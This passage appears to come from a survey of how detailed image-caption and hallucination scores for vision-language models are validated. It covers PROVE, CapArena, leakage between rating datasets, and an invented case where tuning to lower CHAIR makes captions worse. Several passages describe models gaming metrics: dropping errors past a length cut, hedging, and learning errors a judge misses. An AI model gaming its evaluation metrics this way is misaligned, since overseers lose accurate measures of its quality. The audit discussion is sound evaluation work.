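The alternative is to publish two numbers and let readers decide how to weight them. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) does this with PROVE, a benchmark of 10,600 open-ended questions about 5,000 photographs. Each photograph has a human-written description, with an average length of 136 words. A language model broke the descriptions into small facts about things, attributes and relations. GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers, each with a short program that looks up the answer in those facts. The benchmark excludes questions whose program failed or returned a different answer from GPT-4o's.

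Let g(x) be the set of facts in a text x. For a question Q with correct answer A, a response Â and a full description C, the two scores are

$$\text{helpfulness}=\frac{\text{facts in } g(A)\setminus g(Q) \text{ that } \hat{A} \text{ covers}}{|g(A)\setminus g(Q)|}$$

$$\text{truthfulness}=\frac{\text{facts in } g(\hat{A}) \text{ that } C \text{ or the image supports}}{|g(\hat{A})|}$$

Removing g(Q) stops a model from earning credit by repeating the question. Checking the image as well as the description keeps true details from being marked wrong when the describer left them out.

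Of twelve models, GPT-4o was the most helpful, scoring 57.9% for helpfulness and 85.7% for truthfulness. The much older LLaVA-1.5 was the most truthful, at 87.3%, but scored 50.5% for helpfulness. InternVL2 with 26 billion parameters came second in helpfulness and last in truthfulness. Prabhu and colleagues describe a trade-off, but the correlation between the two scores was +0.1, so they were nearly unrelated. Excluding the most helpful and the least helpful model changes the correlation to −0.57, so the evidence for a trade-off depends on which models are included. It is safer to conclude that progress in helpfulness had not brought progress in truthfulness.

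Truthfulness is also harder to measure than helpfulness. The scores' correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness, and the truthfulness score was 11% too high on average. The gap between the most and least truthful models was only five points. The errors arise partly because the program matches facts by similarity of meaning. GPT-4o misread a pocket watch showing 8:30 as 10:10 and still scored 74% for helpfulness and 75% for truthfulness on that question. A model trained on these scores could do well by giving the right kind of answer, such as a time of day, even when the answer is incorrect.

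### Agreement with human ratings

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of automatic scores with human judgments for detailed captions. Annotators made 6,522 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two descriptions of the same photograph or declaring a tie. The descriptions came from 14 models and from people. Cheng and colleagues then checked how often each automatic score matched the annotators' choice, and how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking from human votes.

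| Score | Same verdict on a pair | Rank correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 |
| METEOR (word overlap, with synonyms) | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| The longer caption wins | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with a human description | 62.7% | 0.94 |

Two annotators gave the same verdict 68.3% of the time, so GPT-4o was not far behind a second person. METEOR was only five points behind GPT-4o on single pairs but clearly worse at ranking models. Its mistakes consistently favoured some models over others, so they did not average out over many captions as random mistakes would.

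CLIPScore's negative correlation contradicts Sarto and colleagues, who concluded that scores of this type stay reliable for long captions. They compared the scores of different models without human ratings of the long captions, so *CapArena* is the better evidence. Cheng and colleagues also found that POPE scores did not separate good captioning models from weaker ones.

GPT-4o's high rank correlation does not show that it can compare a model before and after tuning, because the two versions are usually similar in quality. When two captions came from models of similar quality, GPT-4o matched the human verdict 55.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a second annotator.

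Newer scores agree with people better on some qualities than on others. *VELA* (2025) proposes a score for long captions and compares how well the score and individual human evaluators predict the ratings in its dataset. The score beat the evaluators on descriptiveness and fluency but fell 6.6 points short on relevance to the image in one test set and 0.3 points short in the other. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) reports mistakes and omissions separately. It breaks a description and an expert's reference into objects, attributes and relations, then uses a language model to check whether each piece of one appears in the other. On descriptions of works of art, PoSh matched the judgments of art history students better than GPT-4o did. But like other scores that rely on a reference, it can count a true detail as a mistake if the expert left it out.

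Published correlations with human ratings can also be inflated when a scoring model's training data includes test samples. Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examined three large collections of ratings, mostly of short captions, that developers use to train and test scoring models. The training set of one collection, Spica, contained 68.4% of the test samples of another, Polaris, with the same human ratings. The scoring model Pearl reached a correlation of 61.3 on Polaris when trained on all of Spica, and 57.6 when trained without the shared samples. It ranked twelfth with the lower figure, whereas the higher one would have put it ahead of every properly tested score.

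Even a clean correlation can mean less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues split Kendall's τ, the usual measure of agreement in ranking, into two parts:

$$\tau=w_{\text{det}}\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1)+w_{\text{rank}}\,\tau_A$$

AUC is the probability that a scorer places an acceptable caption above one with the lowest human rating, and τ_A measures how well it orders the acceptable captions. The weights depend only on the mix of captions in the test. Most of the lowest-rated captions clearly belong to a different picture, and current scorers detect them with an AUC of about 0.96. On Polaris, detecting these captions alone yields a τ of about 0.42, which is about 70% of the best scorer's total. A scorer can therefore agree well with people on such a test and still be poor at finding a single invented object, such as a bench, in an otherwise good caption.

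### An invented case

In this invented example, a team tunes a captioning model until its CHAIR score falls, then has the original and tuned versions describe the same 100 photographs. People have listed 1,000 facts worth mentioning about those photographs, 400 of which are objects on CHAIR's list. Each true claim covers one fact. The middle column shows the original captions cut to the length of the tuned model's captions.

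| | Original | Original, first 60 words | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per caption | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Listed objects, true / false | 300 / 30 | 240 / 15 | 240 / 12 |
| Unlisted objects, true / false | 150 / 12 | 120 / 8 | 110 / 30 |
| Colours, counts and relations, true / false | 150 / 18 | 120 / 12 | 100 / 30 |
| All claims, true / false | 600 / 60 | 480 / 35 | 450 / 72 |
| Facts missed | 400 | 520 | 550 |
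| CHAIRi | 9.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| False share of all claims | 9.1% | 6.8% | 13.8% |

The tuned model's CHAIRi score is better by almost half, but in the full count the original model makes more true claims and fewer false ones. The original's precision and recall are both higher, so its Fβ score is higher at any β. Auditors can find this out in stages, starting with the checks that take the least effort.

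### Length and coverage

Comparing captions at the same length removes most of the apparent gain, because cutting the original captions at 60 words already lowers CHAIRi from 9.1% to 5.9%. This check takes little work, since a team can cut existing captions or fit a line as LeHaCE does. But a model optimized for length-matched CHAIR could fill its 60 words with remarks that name no objects, or put its doubtful claims after the cut. The check is also unfair to a model that can write longer captions without more errors, and the *CapArena* votes suggest that people often value the extra detail.

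The next check is coverage, the share of listed objects that a caption names. The tuned model names 60% and the original 75%, although their coverage is equal at 60 words. Measuring coverage requires no extra labelling where annotations exist, but papers still differ in how they report it. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) reports AMBER's Cover separately but leaves it out of its combined score, while *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) lists only CHAIR, Hal and Cog. A model rewarded for coverage could name objects based on what is likely to be in the scene rather than what it detects in the image.

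### Errors off the list

After these two checks, the tuned model still looks slightly better at equal length, with 12 false listed objects against 15. But it does worse on unlisted objects, with 30 false ones against 8. An open-vocabulary scorer can look for these, but it requires some computing or fees for a judge model, and it raises many false alarms. The team should therefore check a sample of the flagged objects by hand for both models, since the rate of false alarms may differ between them. If a model is tuned to pass this check, its errors could shift again, from invented objects to wrong colours, counts and positions, or be hidden by hedges such as "possibly".

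### Looking at the pictures

To find the 30 false colours, counts and relations, people have to check whole captions against the photographs. They should not know which model wrote which caption, and they should mark omissions as well as errors. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), human annotators flagged only hallucinations, so the paper had to split its score into two parts and compare only one of them with the annotators' marks.

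The art history students in *PoSh* needed 18 minutes to mark the mistakes and omissions in one description, at $22 an hour. At those rates, marking the 200 captions in the example would take 60 hours and cost about $1,300. Choosing the better caption of each pair is much faster, but it doesn't show which errors changed. At *CapArena*'s average of 142 seconds per pair, 100 pairs would take about four hours.

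A judge model is cheaper still, and a small human sample can show whether it is accurate enough for the task. For *PVFH-Bench* (2026), people graded 200 answers about objects without seeing the automatic grade, and agreed with the grading model on 95.5% of them. Long captions are much harder to judge. For *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had professional annotators correct captions of about 200 words written by Gemini-3-Pro, at a cost of 12 to 17 yuan per caption, and then asked other models to mark the wrong words. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.12 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.07. On errors that a program had planted in correct captions, they scored 0.66 and 0.45. Matching the exact words is a strict standard, and newer models may do better, but the gap confirms that how well a model finds planted errors doesn't predict how well it finds real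 ones.

Models can also learn to win human approval without writing more accurate captions. People miss small errors in long texts, and they may favor a caption because it sounds confident and fluent. *CapArena* told its annotators to ignore length and style for this reason. It helps to inspect the captions whose automatic score rose most, because an exploit is most likely to show there. Yao and colleagues single out the same group in their newly rewarded failure rate. After tuning, a judge model should be checked against a new sample of human judgments, since the captioning model may have learned to make errors that the judge overlooks.

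### A score that nobody optimised

The last check uses a measurement that played no part in training, choosing settings or selecting examples. In the invented case, the team could write 200 new questions about the photographs and count how many a person can answer from each model's captions alone. Good questions take time to write, and they become less reliable as the team reuses them, because of the adaptive overfitting described earlier.

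Zhang and colleagues propose similar rules for scoring models: test only on samples absent from the training data, train at least three times with different seeds, and compare two scores on the same images. These rules also suit captioning models.

Once a good metric is published, it is harder to reserve for independent checks, because developers can use it while building their models. *CapArena* includes an automatic version that costs $4 per test, which is cheap enough to run after every change to a model. Ananthram and colleagues introduced PoSh as a measure of description quality and, in the same paper, used it as a training reward. This produced better descriptions than ordinary fine-tuning, but PoSh is no longer an independent check on a model trained this way.
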